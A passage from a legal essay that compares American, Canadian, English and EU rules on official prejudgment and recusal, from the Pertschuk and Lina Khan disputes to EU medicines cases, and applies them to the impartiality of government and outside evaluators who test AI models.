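He was blunter in his letters. The day after the speech, he sent out copies and told one correspondent that he had tried to lay the groundwork for "a fundamental assault on television advertising directed toward young children". A week later he wrote to the head of the Food and Drug Administration that "children's advertising is inherently unfair". He explained that the FTC could avoid having to prove that sugared cereals harm health and would need to show only a substantial controversy about sugar, which he called "a much lower burden of proof".

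In April 1978 the FTC proposed a rule banning all television advertising directed at children too young to understand what advertising is for. The rule would also ban advertising the sugary foods worst for teeth to older children, and require advertisers of other sugary foods to pay for health messages to balance their ads. Trade associations asked Pertschuk to step aside. He declined, arguing that he had discussed an issue and not any particular company, and the other commissioners supported him. The associations sued, and the cereal maker Kellogg joined them.

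In November 1978 Judge Gesell of the federal district court barred Pertschuk from the proceeding, ruling that he had prejudged issues of fact and had also appeared to do so. The judge applied the *Cinderella* test because Congress had given this kind of FTC rulemaking some features of a trial. Parties could cross-examine witnesses on certain disputed facts, and a court could set aside a rule that lacked substantial evidence.

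The appeals court reversed him by two votes to one. Judge Tamm, who had also written *Cinderella*, reasoned that making a rule is different from judging a case, even when the rulemaking includes extra procedures. The proposal would govern a whole industry in the future, and it rested on legislative facts. If Congress itself had banned the advertisements, nobody could have challenged its members for having made up their minds. Congress had given that power to the FTC, and commissioners could not use it well unless they could discuss policy in public. The law also required them to publish reasons for a proposed rule before hearing comments on it, so they had to form a tentative view first.

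The majority drew on *Hortonville* and *Cement Institute*, although both cases had arisen from proceedings against particular parties. In *Hortonville*, the U.S. Supreme Court had said that a public stand on a related policy question is not enough by itself to disqualify a decision-maker. The majority held that a court should remove a commissioner from such a rulemaking only if the challenger proves that he has "an unalterably closed mind" about something critical to the outcome. This test, known as the closed-mind standard, depends on whether the official can still change his mind, whereas the *Cinderella* test depends on what an observer would think. The proof must also be "clear and convincing", which is more than the usual civil requirement that a claim be more likely true than not.

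Pertschuk passed this test without much trouble. The majority thought he had proposed a legal theory, with the factual assumptions it needed, and could still change his mind. His claims about children were general and did not concern any particular advertiser's conduct. He had also made the challenged remarks before the rule was formally proposed, which the judges considered the best time for a rule-maker to try out ideas. They treated his letters as repeating the speech.

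Judge MacKinnon, dissenting, thought the majority had made the evidence sound much milder than it was. He quoted the letters at length, along with a *Newsweek* interview in which Pertschuk said, "I am committed to taking action." He would have removed any commissioner shown to have a substantial bias or prejudgment about a critical fact, using the ordinary civil burden of proof. He also thought Pertschuk failed even the majority's test. He would still have let commissioners discuss policy, but not spend months campaigning on the basic facts they would have to decide.

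MacKinnon found some support in an article by Antonin Scalia, then a law professor, who later wrote the majority opinion in *White*. Scalia had difficulty recalling "so vigorous an expression of prejudgement in a pending proceeding". But he also observed that nobody had ever treated such statements as disqualifying in informal rulemaking. He thought the difficulty arose because Congress had created a procedure halfway between a rulemaking and a trial.

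Pertschuk withdrew from the proceeding even though he had won the right to take part. The advertisers had lost in court, but they got much of what they wanted through politics. In 1980 Congress barred the FTC from basing a children's advertising rule on unfairness, and the agency dropped the proposal the following year.

### Former advocates and a "fait accompli"

Later rulings applied the closed-mind standard to officials who had been advocates before they joined the federal government. In *Lead Industries Association v. EPA* (1980), the lead industry objected to David Hawkins, a senior Environmental Protection Agency official who had been a lawyer for the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group that had sued to make the agency regulate lead in the air. In *C & W Fish Co. v. Fox* (1991), a fishing company objected to William Fox, the federal fisheries chief, who had opposed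 drift gillnets while on a Florida fisheries commission and then approved a federal ban on using them for Atlantic king mackerel. The D.C. Circuit rejected both objections.

A challenger did succeed in *Nehemiah Corp. of America v. Jackson* (2008), in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California. The Department of Housing and Urban Development had adopted a rule against down-payment assistance in which a nonprofit gives a home buyer the money and the seller later reimburses the nonprofit. Hochstein (2008) reported that during the 90-day comment period, the department's secretary, Alphonso Jackson, had told journalists that the proposal was "a fait accompli". The judge agreed that this showed an unalterably closed mind and told the department to reconsider the rule without Jackson.

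Jackson erred mainly in when he spoke and what he spoke about. Pertschuk had argued for a rule before his agency proposed one, but Jackson treated the outcome as settled when the public was still sending in comments. The judge also noted that Jackson had not taken part in the initial rulemaking, so excluding him would burden the department little or not at all. A court might be more reluctant to remove an official who was doing that work.

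### Is the closed-mind standard too hard to meet?

MacKinnon complained that the standard protected biased officials with a fence "horse high, pig tight and bull strong." A closed mind is nearly impossible to prove unless the official announces it, as Jackson in effect did. Officials who have decided everything in advance can usually avoid removal by saying they have an open mind, so the standard may do more to make officials careful about what they say than to make them fair.

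Its defenders reply that governments appoint policymakers for their views. Judge Leventhal, who agreed with Tamm, wrote that agency leaders take office "with the expectation that they have a personal disposition to enforce" the law vigorously. He thought it absurd to imagine an agency starting a rulemaking without first believing there was an abuse to correct. Tamm added that the president and the Senate choose commissioners, and that judges who removed them for their opinions would be taking sides in politics.

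MacKinnon answered that an elected legislature has safeguards that a commission lacks. Voters can remove a representative within two years, and one biased member has little influence among 535 legislators but a good deal more on a commission of five.

The appointment argument is persuasive for the head of an agency but much weaker for a technical evaluator, who was not chosen by a president for her views or questioned about them by senators. The lenient rule also depends on outsiders being able to see a proposal, respond to it and ask a court to review the final reasons. Those checks reduce the harm from an official's strong views, because she still has to justify the result to people who disagree with her.

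### The Administrative Conference's minimum standards

The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal body that advises agencies on procedure, took up the problem soon after the Pertschuk ruling. Its Recommendation 80-4, *Decisional Officials’ Participation in Rulemaking Proceedings* (1980), drew on a study by the law professor Peter Strauss. Its rationale was that courtroom ideas of bias fit rulemaking poorly, since governments often choose policymakers "precisely because they have previously declared their beliefs". Congress controls rulemaking procedure by statute, and ACUS wanted agencies to manage their own officials without giving courts more grounds for intervening. It still thought a rule would lose public acceptance if people believed its makers had a conflict of interest, an inflexible view of the facts or open hostility to one side.

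The Conference proposed minimum standards only for officials who decide the content of rules. Each agency should publish a procedure for challenging such an official, and any official should be free to withdraw. Officials should not take part in making a rule that would distinctively favour their own finances or those of their immediate family. New officials should wait for a cooling-off period before taking part in proceedings that specifically affect their last employer's finances. Membership of an association would not ordinarily be a reason to exclude an official.

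The Conference would disqualify officials for prejudgment on narrower grounds than the courts. It would do so only for a closed mind about specific facts that the agency has to settle on the evidence in the proceeding, and never for views on policy. But it was stricter with officials than the courts in accepting the ordinary civil burden of proof. It also asked officials to avoid "intemperate expression" that suggests an irrevocable commitment to one outcome. It considered voicing opinions on policy to Congress, the public and the industry a normal part of the job.

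These standards would have distinguished between some of the complaints in the recent AI disputes. Paul Christiano's association with effective altruism would not ordinarily have counted against him. If Anthropic was Collin Burns's last employer, the obvious measure would have been to let him keep his job but bar him for a time from matters specifically affecting the company's finances.

### Which category does AI work fall into?

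Setting a danger threshold resembles rulemaking. Suppose an agency decides that a model is dangerous if it gives a novice a certain amount of extra help in making a pathogen. The threshold applies to every developer and rests on general facts and estimates of risk. It would still be a rule if only one company's models currently came near it. In *United States v. Florida East Coast Railway* (1973), which Tamm relied on, the U.S. Supreme Court treated a charge for using other railways' rolling stock as a rule because it covered all carriers. The dissenters had warned that the charge could devastate a particular line.

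Judging one company's model is more like adjudication. The evaluator must determine whether this model, with these safeguards, gives that much help. The developer can dispute the answer with its own evidence, and an adverse finding may hurt the developer without affecting its rivals.

Most of these findings are advisory, which is one objection to applying the stricter standard to them. A developer that disliked a report from the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) would probably have no due process claim, because the report alone takes away no liberty or property. The constitutional rule does not bind METR, which is a private body. But some reasons for the stricter standard apply even without the power to issue orders. An evaluator who has already announced that a model is dangerous will find it awkward to report otherwise, even if no one has to act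 on the report. Officials with real power may also rely on the report.

*Withrow* suggests tolerating a preliminary view in an advisory finding if the company can answer it before someone else decides with an open mind. If officials just adopt the evaluator's conclusion, she has in practice judged the case, and people can reasonably expect her to meet the standard for a judge.

A better objection is that an evaluation is partly a forecast. The law professor Kenneth Davis, whom MacKinnon quoted, thought that facts lie on a spectrum between adjudicative and legislative. A model's score on a test is close to the adjudicative end. Predicting from that score whether someone will use the model to cause a disaster requires general beliefs about attackers, defences and the spread of technology, which are more like legislative facts. An evaluator will inevitably start with opinions about these, but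 she has much less excuse for having already decided what the score will be.

Under Executive Order 14409, the director of the National Security Agency both sets the threshold and rules on particular models. By analogy, the more lenient closed-mind standard suits the first job, and the disinterested-observer test suits the second. But the case for leniency on the threshold is weaker than it was for Pertschuk. Advertisers could read and contest his agency's proposal, whereas the White House finalised its testing framework without publishing it. The closed-mind standard fits NIST's draft practices for evaluating uplift better, because anyone can comment on them.

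### The signatory and the sceptic under American law

If the agency asked both evaluators to help write its danger threshold, the closed-mind standard would be unlikely to disqualify either. The signatory's letter calls for a halt to frontier training, which does not commit her to any particular threshold. The sceptic has gone further by calling the fears unfounded, but a challenger would need clear and convincing proof that no evidence could change his mind. The court let Pertschuk stay even though he had said more than either evaluator.

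If they tested the new model, the disinterested-observer test would apply to them, and they would probably pass that too, because neither has said anything about the model or its developer. The sceptic does hold a factual belief about a class of models that includes this one, but the cement commissioners were allowed to judge the respondents' pricing system even though they believed the whole system was illegal.

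The answer would change if either of them took a position on the case during the test. Suppose the signatory told a conference of campaigners that the developer's new model could obviously help someone build a weapon. Her statement would be roughly comparable to Dixon's speech in Denver. Under *Cinderella*, the developer could ask for a new assessment without her, even if everyone else on the team agreed with her findings.

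If the sceptic told an industry audience that the model was obviously harmless, he would have prejudged the case just as badly, but the developer would have no reason to complain. The campaign group would, but Kuehn's account of due process suggests that it would struggle to bring a constitutional claim, because a challenger must show that its own liberty or property is at risk. American due process law would therefore protect the developer from the signatory better than the public from the sceptic.

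## Where do Canadian, British and European courts draw the line?

In American law, the test for prejudgment depends mainly on the kind of decision an official is making. Canadian courts also consider when the official spoke, because the same board may investigate a company and then judge it. English courts ask whether a decision-maker merely leaned towards a result or had already settled on it. The EU's highest court has looked more at how institutions choose their experts, and it can fault the choice of even an expert who has never commented publicly on the case.

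### A consumer advocate on the utilities board

Andy Wells, a city councillor in St. John's and a consumer advocate, sat on the board that regulated Newfoundland's telephone company. In 1988 he and four other commissioners were due to hold a public hearing on the pay and benefits of the company's executives. Before it began, Wells told the press that the benefits were "ludicrous" and "unconscionable". The company objected to his taking part, but the board decided that it could not remove one of its own members. Wells kept giving interviews after the hearing started. In August 1989 a three-to-two majority that included Wells ruled against an improved pension plan and ordered a refund to customers for some executive expenses.

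The Supreme Court of Canada decided the company's appeal in *Newfoundland Telephone Company Limited v. Board of Commissioners of Public Utilities* (1992). Justice Cory, writing for a unanimous court, explained that every public body has a duty of fairness, but its extent depends on what the body does. A tribunal that works like a court must avoid any reasonable apprehension of bias. Courts will disqualify elected councillors only if they have prejudged a matter so thoroughly that arguing with them would be futile. Cory placed the utilities board nearer to the councillors because it dealt mostly with policy, and he saw no reason why a consumer advocate should not sit on such a board.

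Cory applied the closed-mind standard to what Wells said during the board's investigation, and those remarks passed. Once the hearing began, the commissioners had to meet the stricter apprehension-of-bias standard, and Wells did not. Cory found that Wells's later remarks also showed a closed mind, so the company would have won even under the more lenient standard. The case therefore establishes that the standard changes, but gives little guidance on remarks that would pass one standard and fail the other. The court declared the board's order void because it thought no later decision could repair a hearing damaged by an apprehension of bias.

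The Supreme Court of Canada set the closed-mind standard in *Old St. Boniface Residents Association Inc. v. Winnipeg (City) et al* (1990), a dispute over a high-rise development. A Winnipeg councillor had joined the developer's discussions with the city and urged the council's finance committee to make land available. He then took part in the decision to rezone the land. A residents' association asked the courts to quash the rezoning and lost.

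Justice Sopinka, for the majority, accepted that some prejudgment is part of a councillor's job. Objectors were entitled to a hearing before members who were "capable of being persuaded", even if those members already held a view. A councillor's public statements would disqualify him only if they expressed a final opinion that nothing could dislodge.

Sopinka applied a different test to personal interests. If a councillor has a stake that other citizens do not share, the court asks whether a reasonably well-informed person would think it might influence him. By analogy, a court would apply this test to an AI official who owned shares in a developer, even if the official was helping to write a general rule. It would apply the closed-mind standard to a colleague who had only campaigned for the rule.

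### When the only product is a report

Wells's board could order refunds, whereas most AI evaluators can only report what they find, so Canada's Gomery inquiry is a closer comparison. In 2004 the government appointed a judge, John Gomery, to investigate a federal programme that had sponsored cultural and sporting events to raise the government's profile, particularly in Quebec. According to the Federal Court (2008), Gomery could report facts and recommend reforms, but his terms of reference barred him from drawing conclusions about anyone's civil or criminal liability. He heard 172 witnesses between September 2004 and June 2005, and gave press interviews in December 2004, while the hearings were still under way.

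Jean Chrétien, who was prime minister when the programme began, challenged the findings about him. The Federal Court held that Gomery's comments on the record, to the media and after the inquiry showed that he had prejudged issues and was not impartial towards Chrétien. It quashed those findings, and the Federal Court of Appeal (2010) rejected the government's appeal. The law firm Harper Grey concluded from the ruling that a decision-maker should engage with a matter only inside the hearing room.

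Another law firm, WeirFoulds, reported that a former public works minister made a similar complaint about the same report and lost in the Federal Court. Someone whose remarks make them unfit to judge one person may still be fit to judge another. Likewise, an evaluator who had attacked one developer might still be able to test a rival's model.

The Gomery ruling gives the subject of an official report more protection than American due process law probably would. It suggests that a developer in Canada could challenge a damaging government evaluation for bias even if the evaluation was not binding.

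### Predisposition and predetermination

The leading English test comes from a case about John Magill, who audited the accounts of Westminster City Council in London. The council's leaders had tried to win votes by selling council homes in marginal wards. Magill certified that the former leader, Dame Shirley Porter, and others owed the council millions of pounds. The law made him investigator, prosecutor and judge in the same matter. He had also announced his provisional findings at a press conference, well before he reached his final decision.

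In *Porter v. Magill* (2001), Porter argued that the auditor, Magill, looked biased because he had held a press conference about his findings and had acted as investigator, prosecutor and judge. In the House of Lords, Lord Hope asked whether a fair-minded and informed observer, having considered the facts, would see "a real possibility" of bias. He thought the press conference was an error of judgement and an exercise in self-promotion. But he rejected the complaint because an informed observer would know that the findings were provisional and that the law required the auditor to do all three jobs.

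That reasoning fits AI evaluators quite well, because they too investigate, interpret the evidence and publish a conclusion. But it does not excuse an evaluator who condemns a model before testing it, because Magill was speaking about provisional findings he had reached by investigating.

English courts are more lenient with councillors. *Bovis Homes Ltd v New Forest District Council*, a planning case from 2002, distinguished predetermination from "a legitimate predisposition towards a particular point of view", in which a councillor favours one side but still weighs the arguments. Predetermination means that the councillor will hold to a view whatever the relevant factors are, which is close to the American idea of an unalterably closed mind.

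In *R (Lewis) v. Redcar* (2008), the Court of Appeal considered how to prove predetermination. Redcar's council had approved a large mixed-use development shortly before a local election, with the ruling coalition's members voting together for it, and a judge had quashed the permission. Landmark Chambers' *R (Lewis) v Redcar & Cleveland Borough Council* records that the Court of Appeal reversed the judge's decision after reviewing English and Commonwealth authorities.

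Under the resulting test, as summarised in New Law Journal's *Judicial Review* (2008), a court must decide for itself whether the councillors had closed minds, or whether the risk that they did was so real that, in the public interest, the decision should not stand. Appearances generally matter less than they would for a judge. The test is somewhat easier for a challenger to meet than the American closed-mind standard, because a serious enough risk is enough, but it still allows politicians to vote with their party.

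Parliament then gave councillors further protection in section 25 of the *Localism Act 2011*, which bars courts from finding that a decision-maker had, or appeared to have, a closed mind "just because" of earlier actions that indicated a view. The Act's official notes give campaigning and public statements as examples. Because of the word "just", a challenger can still rely on other evidence, such as a councillor's refusal to listen at the meeting.

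Section 25 has covered some fairly blunt conduct. In *IM Properties v. Lichfield* (2014), a committee chairman had emailed members of his party telling them how to vote. According to the barristers' chambers 11KBW, the judge applied section 25 and found that the email was not "so strident" as to take away the recipients' discretion. She also relied on the debate, which was wide-ranging and showed no sign of closed minds.

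A commentator in Local Government Lawyer argued that the section only restated existing law, and that Parliament passed it because a "folk memory" of older cases had led people to think that councillors with a known view could not vote. If so, cautious advice had kept councillors out of decisions that the courts would have let them make, and an AI agency with vague rules on prejudgment could do the same to its own decision-makers.

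Section 25 protects councillors in England and Wales, but not the staff of the AI Security Institute, who are not elected and make no promises to voters. The staff would have to rely on the common law, and a court would probably be less forgiving if they were judging a particular company than if they were advising on policy.

### The medicines assessor

Article 41 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights gives everyone the right to have EU institutions handle their affairs impartially. The EU courts divide this duty into two parts. Subjective impartiality means that nobody dealing with the matter shows personal bias or prejudice. Objective impartiality means that the institution provides enough safeguards to exclude any legitimate doubt about bias. An institution can therefore breach the duty even if everyone involved is personally fair.

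*August Wolff v. Commission* (2019) was decided on the objective part. August Wolff, a German company that sold a hormone cream called Linoladiol N, was suing Germany's medicines agency for refusing to renew the cream's authorisation. While that case was pending, the European Medicines Agency's committee on human medicines began its own review of the cream and appointed an employee of the German agency as lead assessor. The committee's opinion led the European Commission to severely restrict the cream's use.

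The Court of Justice found that the committee had not guaranteed the lead assessor's impartiality. Oppenhoff (2019), the law firm that represented the company, said the ruling ended a 14-year dispute. Brizmohun (2019), in *Doubts Over Impartiality Trigger New EMA Estradiol Cream Safety Review*, reported that the agency would have to redo its safety review.

The company did not have to show that the assessor had said or done anything hostile in order to win. The assessor's employer had already decided against the product and was defending that decision in court, and a lead assessor has considerable influence over a committee's conclusions. The doubt about impartiality came from the employer's position on the product, so a promise by the assessor to stay quiet would not have removed it.

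D & A Pharma applied to sell Hopveus, a treatment for alcohol dependence, and was refused after the medicines committee consulted an expert group. The Court of Justice of the European Union (2024) annulled the refusal because one member of the group had a conflict of interest. Walder Wyss' *European Court of Justice, Decision C-291/22 P of 14 March 2024* (2024) points out that an agency cannot require the applicant to prove that the expert was actually biased.

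The Court of Justice of the European Union does not accept every association as grounds for doubting an expert's impartiality, however. In *Germany and Estonia v Pharma Mar and Commission* (2023), it set aside a lower court's ruling that treated experts employed by a university hospital as if they worked for a drug company. An AI regulator could cite this judgment if a provider objected to an academic merely because her university had dealings with a competitor.

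### What this means for the AI Office

Article 41 binds the European Commission, so it applies when the AI Office evaluates a general-purpose model or prepares a case for a fine. The AI Act also lets the Commission appoint outside experts to evaluate a model on its behalf. A provider that lost access to the EU market would have good reason to look into who those experts were and where they had worked.

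The AI Office would repeat the mistake in *August Wolff* if it chose a model's lead evaluator from the staff of a national testing body that had publicly declared the model unsafe and was being sued by the provider. METR's contract with the Office raises a milder version of the problem, because METR might have to reassess something it had already criticised. An earlier report is weaker grounds for doubting impartiality than a lawsuit, but the Office would still be safer giving the lead role to someone else.

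None of these medicines cases was about an expert's views on policy. An official who has called for slower AI development has no tie like the assessor's in *August Wolff*, so a provider would need a different argument to remove her. The provider would have a better chance if she had publicly judged its own model, because that might well raise a legitimate doubt. One badly chosen expert may force the Office to start again while the model stays on sale.

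### Does judging by stages suit AI evaluation?

The Canadian approach is attractive for AI because it lets people with strong opinions become regulators but requires them to show restraint when they start to judge a particular company. Newfoundland's board held a formal hearing, so everyone could see when the stricter standard began. That point would be harder to identify for an AI evaluator, who may investigate an incident, test the model, show the developer a draft, test a corrected version and publish without anything like a hearing.

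Commissioners make their most important choices after hearing the evidence, but an evaluator makes some of hers at the start, when she plans the tests. If the lenient standard applied until she had a draft report, it would cover the period when a closed mind could do the most harm.

An agency could avoid this by setting the date itself. The most sensible date is the day it assigns an evaluator to a model, because her choices start affecting the developer that day. The stricter standard would apply until the agency published its final report, and only to what she said about that model or its developer. She could still discuss AI policy in general.

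This would work less well for embedded evaluators, whose access to a company may have no end date. They would in effect always be at the hearing stage for that company. This would restrict them heavily, although they could still express policy positions.

*Porter v. Magill* suggests applying one test throughout an evaluation instead of dividing it into stages. The imagined observer would know how evaluations work and which findings were provisional. This suits evaluators who have to publish interim results, for example to warn people about a dangerous flaw. But nobody can be sure beforehand what the observer would think, and an evaluator deciding whether to accept an interview needs a rule she can apply immediately. A fixed date, with an exception for authorised warnings, is better for such decisions.

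### The signatory and the sceptic outside America

In Canada, both evaluators could probably help write a danger threshold. Both have expressed strong opinions, but neither opinion shows that the speaker cannot be persuaded. English law would probably reach the same result by treating their views as predispositions.

If they tested the new model, an observer's test would apply. As in the United States, both would probably pass it if judged only on their earlier statements. If either gave an interview about the model halfway through the work, the Wells and Gomery cases would support an objection. In England it would help a little if the evaluator had described actual results and called them provisional.

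The EU's approach could rank the two differently. Suppose the sceptic were on loan from a national agency that was defending its own clearance of the model in court, while the signatory had no such connection. Under *August Wolff*, there would then be more reason to keep him from leading the evaluation than to exclude her, even though she had signed a letter.

The campaign group that objects to the sceptic might also have a better chance in Canada than in the United States. In *Old St. Boniface*, the decision had favoured the developer, and the court considered local residents' claim that an official was biased in the developer's favour. A court might still refuse to hear the campaign group, because the residents' interest in the land next door was more concrete than the public's interest in a safe model.

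## When must someone step aside, or stay silent, on a single case?

Courts usually consider an official's bias after the decision, when the only remedy may be to redo the work. Recusal, which means stepping aside from one case while keeping the job, deals with the problem beforehand. Any recusal procedure has to specify who raises a concern about bias, who rules on it, what test they apply, what they write down and who takes over the work.

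### The American rule for federal employees

The main rule for US executive branch staff, including those at CAISSI, is 5 CFR 2635.502, set out in the Office of Government Ethics' *Personal and business relationships* (2025). CustomsMobile's *Personal and business relationships* shows the rule still in force in August 2026.

The employee usually raises the doubt about her own impartiality. She first asks whether her task is a "particular matter involving specific parties", such as a contract or an investigation. A test of one company's model would probably count. She then asks whether it could affect the finances of someone in her household, or whether she has a "covered relationship" with a party or its representative. If so, she considers whether a reasonable person who knew the relevant facts would question her impartiality. If they would, she does not take part unless an official designated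 by the agency clears her. That official can also intervene without being asked.

Covered relationships include close relatives, business partners, and the employers of a spouse, parent or child. They also include anyone the employee has worked for in the past year and any organisation in which she is active, for example by holding office, acting as a spokesperson or spending significant time promoting its programmes. Paying dues or giving money does not by itself make her active, and political parties are exempt.

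The reasonable person is assumed to know the facts, which can help the employee. In one official example, a Defense Department employee tests a contractor's avionics, and his adult child takes a job in the contractor's human resources division. He can justifiably continue the testing because the child's work has nothing to do with avionics, and his reputation for honesty is not a factor.

Friends are not on the list, but an employee worried about some other circumstance can use the same process. In another example, the head of an office testing a jet engine could reasonably decide to step aside because her lifelong best friend runs the division that makes it. The example is close to SE Gyges's complaint about METR's social ties, although the federal rule does not bind METR.

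Even when a reasonable person would doubt an employee's impartiality, the designated official can authorise her to take part if the government's need for her outweighs those doubts. The official may consider how much discretion the role involves, how sensitive the matter is and how hard it would be to find someone else. For example, a new employee of the Securities and Exchange Commission might have to stay out of an insider-trading investigation of her last firm but could review one of its routine filings. The official cannot authorise an employee to take part if that would break the criminal law on financial interests.

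The procedure leaves few records. The employee recuses herself by not doing the work, and she seldom has to file a written statement. The official has to put an authorisation in writing only if the employee asks. Outsiders may never learn that an evaluator had a tie to a developer and received permission to test its model anyway.

### Former employees and campaigners

An evaluator who leaves an AI company to join CAISI would normally have to stay out of tests of that company's models for a year after leaving, even if she sold her shares in it. For political appointees, the Department of Commerce (2019), NIST's parent department, also counted anyone they had worked for in the two years before their appointment.

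She might also have to avoid some work on rival models. In one federal example, an employee is trying to buy a restaurant from a property developer. He should not evaluate the developer's bid for a government lease, or a competitor's bid. By the same reasoning, our evaluator should stay out of any exercise that ranks her old company's model against others.

She could help write a general danger threshold on her first day, because a rule for the whole industry does not involve specific parties. In 2025 Shannon Griffo, an ethics lawyer at the Environmental Protection Agency, similarly wrote that a new official could take part in rulemakings but should not work on comments from a former employer until the year was over. CAISSI could apply the same limit to comments on its draft practices for evaluating uplift.

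The rule restricts campaigners much less. An evaluator who is the spokesperson for a group that wants to halt frontier training has a covered relationship with the group, but the group is not a party to a model test. She would have to step aside if, for example, her agency were deciding a complaint the group had filed about the model. The signatory is even less likely to have to step aside, since signing a letter does not make her an active member of any group.

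Oddly, the rule bars a junior engineer who left a developer eleven months ago from testing its models, but may allow someone who leads a campaign against frontier developers to test them. The Office of Government Ethics evidently meant to protect opinions, because it added a note warning against reading the rule to exclude employees for their "political, religious, or moral views". The note covers the signatory's letter fairly well. It less clearly protects the sceptic, whose claim is mostly factual, and it would hardly protect either of them after a public verdict on the model.

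A manager can avoid deciding whether someone must step aside by reassigning the work. According to a note to the preceding section, reproduced by CustomsMobile, supervisors may do this to address concerns about appearance that the ethics rules don't cover. For example, a manager could give the signatory a different model to test. That would be quick and would imply no fault, but a manager could use the same power to sideline anyone whose opinions were unwelcome.

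### Amazon, Facebook and Lina Khan

Lina Khan had spent years criticising large technology companies before she became chair of the FTC in June 2021. She had been legal director of the Open Markets Institute, an advocacy group, and then counsel to a House subcommittee whose staff report concluded that Facebook had monopoly power. Within weeks of her arrival, Amazon and Facebook each asked her to step aside from matters involving them.

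Policy experts told S&P Global that Facebook and Amazon wanted their cases heard in federal court, where they might do better. The Office of Senator Warren (2021) responded to the recusal requests by citing Khan's Senate testimony that she had no "financial conflicts or personal ties" of the kind that require recusal. The FTC's secretary rejected Facebook's petition on procedural grounds, because no proceeding was pending before the agency. Amazon's request had also not succeeded by February 2023, according to Fortune (2023).

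In August 2021 Khan joined a 3–2 vote to file an amended complaint against Facebook in federal court. Facebook argued that her vote made the complaint invalid. Judge James Boasberg of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia disagreed in *Federal Trade Commission v. Facebook Inc* (2022). He reasoned that *Cinderella* did not apply because Khan had voted to bring a case, not to decide one. That made her more like a prosecutor, who may believe the defendant broke the law but may not act out of personal hostility or for money. He found no sign of either and no covered relationship. He also thought the president had presumably chosen her largely for her published views.

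An AI official who decides whether to investigate a company is in much the same position. An evaluator who reports whether the company's model is dangerous is closer to a judge, and Khan's next dispute concerned that judge-like role.

In July 2022 the FTC sued in federal court to stop Meta, formerly Facebook, from buying Within Unlimited, which made a virtual-reality fitness app. In August it opened a second case before its own administrative judge. The commissioners would hear any appeal, so Khan might have to judge the purchase herself. Meta (2022) asked her to step aside and reserved the right to ask again in later matters. Louis Virelli, a law professor who had predicted that Meta's first request would fail, told Euronews (2022) that the company's argument was stronger this time.

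The FTC's top ethics official, Lorielle Pankey, advised Khan to recuse herself because Khan had "fairly recently" and repeatedly called on the FTC to block any future purchase by Facebook. Pankey thought this would lead a reasonable person to question Khan's impartiality as a judge, though she did not think that taking part would in itself violate federal ethics rules. According to Bloomberg Law's *FTC Rejected Ethics Advice for Khan Recusal on Meta Case* (2023), Pankey left the choice to Khan, who did not recuse herself.

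The FTC's rules then required the other commissioners to decide without her, and two of the three voted to let her stay. In the FTC's *Order Denying Petition for Recusal*, they argued that her remarks had mostly concerned social networking and that the Within deal did not exist when she made them. She had also spoken before joining the agency, whereas Dixon was the sitting chairman when he spoke about pending cases. They added that Meta had completed other acquisitions unchallenged while she was chair.

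Wilson, the third commissioner, replied in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Christine S. Wilson* that her colleagues had defined the case too narrowly. In 2017 Khan had co-signed a letter asking the FTC to block Facebook's acquisitions. The next year she said that if the company announced another one, she hoped the FTC would "look at that very closely and block it". In 2020 she wrote that Facebook was repeating its strategy in virtual reality. Wilson saw no evidence that Khan had ever considered any of the unchallenged deals and decided to let it through.

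Wilson also relied on *American Cyanamid Co. v. FTC* (1966), in which a federal appeals court disqualified Dixon from an antibiotics case because he had investigated the same companies and facts for a Senate subcommittee. The majority said virtual reality had barely come up in Khan's House investigation. Wilson answered with a chart that matched passages in the House report to passages in the FTC's complaint.

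Wilson had the better argument, at least about Khan's role as a judge. Khan had named the company and the result she wanted, which is closer to taking a position on a case than on a policy. The majority's reasoning would lead to strange results in AI testing. An evaluator who had said that no model from a certain company should ever go on sale could test the company's next model, because it did not exist when she spoke. A federal court refused to stop the Within purchase, and no judge ruled on whether Khan could have decided the case.

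Laurence Tribe, a constitutional lawyer, objected to companies' attempts to disqualify officials in this way. He argued that officials usually abuse power by going easy on a company, whereas these companies feared that Khan would enforce the law. He compared her with Jonathan Kanter of the Justice Department, whom Google had tried to disqualify because of his earlier work against it in private practice. Tribe's argument is a good defence of officials who bring cases, but it helps little in the Within dispute, because Khan was due to decide that case.

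### Who checks the decision?

The public did not learn the details of Pankey's advice for months because the majority had blacked out parts of Wilson's dissent, arguing that staff would not advise candidly if they expected publication. Bloomberg obtained the full memo in June 2023. By then Khan had told a House hearing that there were no instances in which she had not followed the ethics official's advice, as Brown (2023) pointed out in *FTC Chair Lina Khan Ignored Ethics Official's Advice About Meta Case*. William Kovacic, a former Republican chair of the FTC, said he knew of no other commissioner who had disregarded such advice.

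The Revolving Door Project's *Letter To IG Katsaros on DAEO Pankey* (2023) then revealed that Pankey herself owned between $15,001 and $50,000 of Meta stock, and asked the agency's inspector general to investigate. The FTC defended her, according to MLex's *FTC defends ethics official who held Meta stocks*. Her reasoning about Khan may still have been sound, but Meta had a strong interest in the answer, so it should have come from someone who owned no Meta stock.

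Nobody could require Khan to follow the advice. Wilson explained that ethics staff can forbid participation when there is a financial interest or a covered relationship, but can only recommend recusal for other reasons.

Even a binding ruling may be hard to enforce against the head of an agency, who is harder to remove from a case than an evaluator with a manager. The National Labor Relations Board (NLRB, 2019) reviewed its recusal procedures after a controversy of its own and declared them strong. Its chairman, John Ring, then learned that the Office of Government Ethics would take no corrective action against a board member who ignored a disqualification ruling, as he recorded in a letter to that office's director (Ring, 2020).

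### Rehnquist's defence of experience

Justice William Rehnquist made the best-known argument for letting people with known opinions stay on a case. In 1972 he joined the five-justice majority that threw out *Laird v. Tatum*, a challenge to a government programme of domestic surveillance. Before becoming a justice, he had headed the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel and testified to Congress about the programme. The challengers asked him to disqualify himself. Rehnquist (1972) refused and published his reasons, which apparently no justice had done before.

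Rehnquist wrote that he had played no part in defending the case while at the department. As for his opinions, he argued that it would be extraordinary if new justices had never expressed a view on constitutional questions earlier in their careers. The line about a blank mind that Scalia quoted in *White* comes from this argument. Rehnquist also pointed out that no one can replace a missing justice, so a withdrawal may leave the Supreme Court evenly split and the question unsettled.

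Rehnquist's argument about experience is persuasive, but it did not fit his own situation very well. In the testimony that his memorandum quotes, he had gone beyond a general view of the law by mentioning this lawsuit by name and doubting that private citizens could bring such a claim. He also ruled on the objection to himself, in a case decided by one vote. Ruling on one's own recusal was normal practice, and eight years later, in *Hanrahan v. Hampton*, Rehnquist (1980) noted that the Court generally leaves such motions to the justice concerned.

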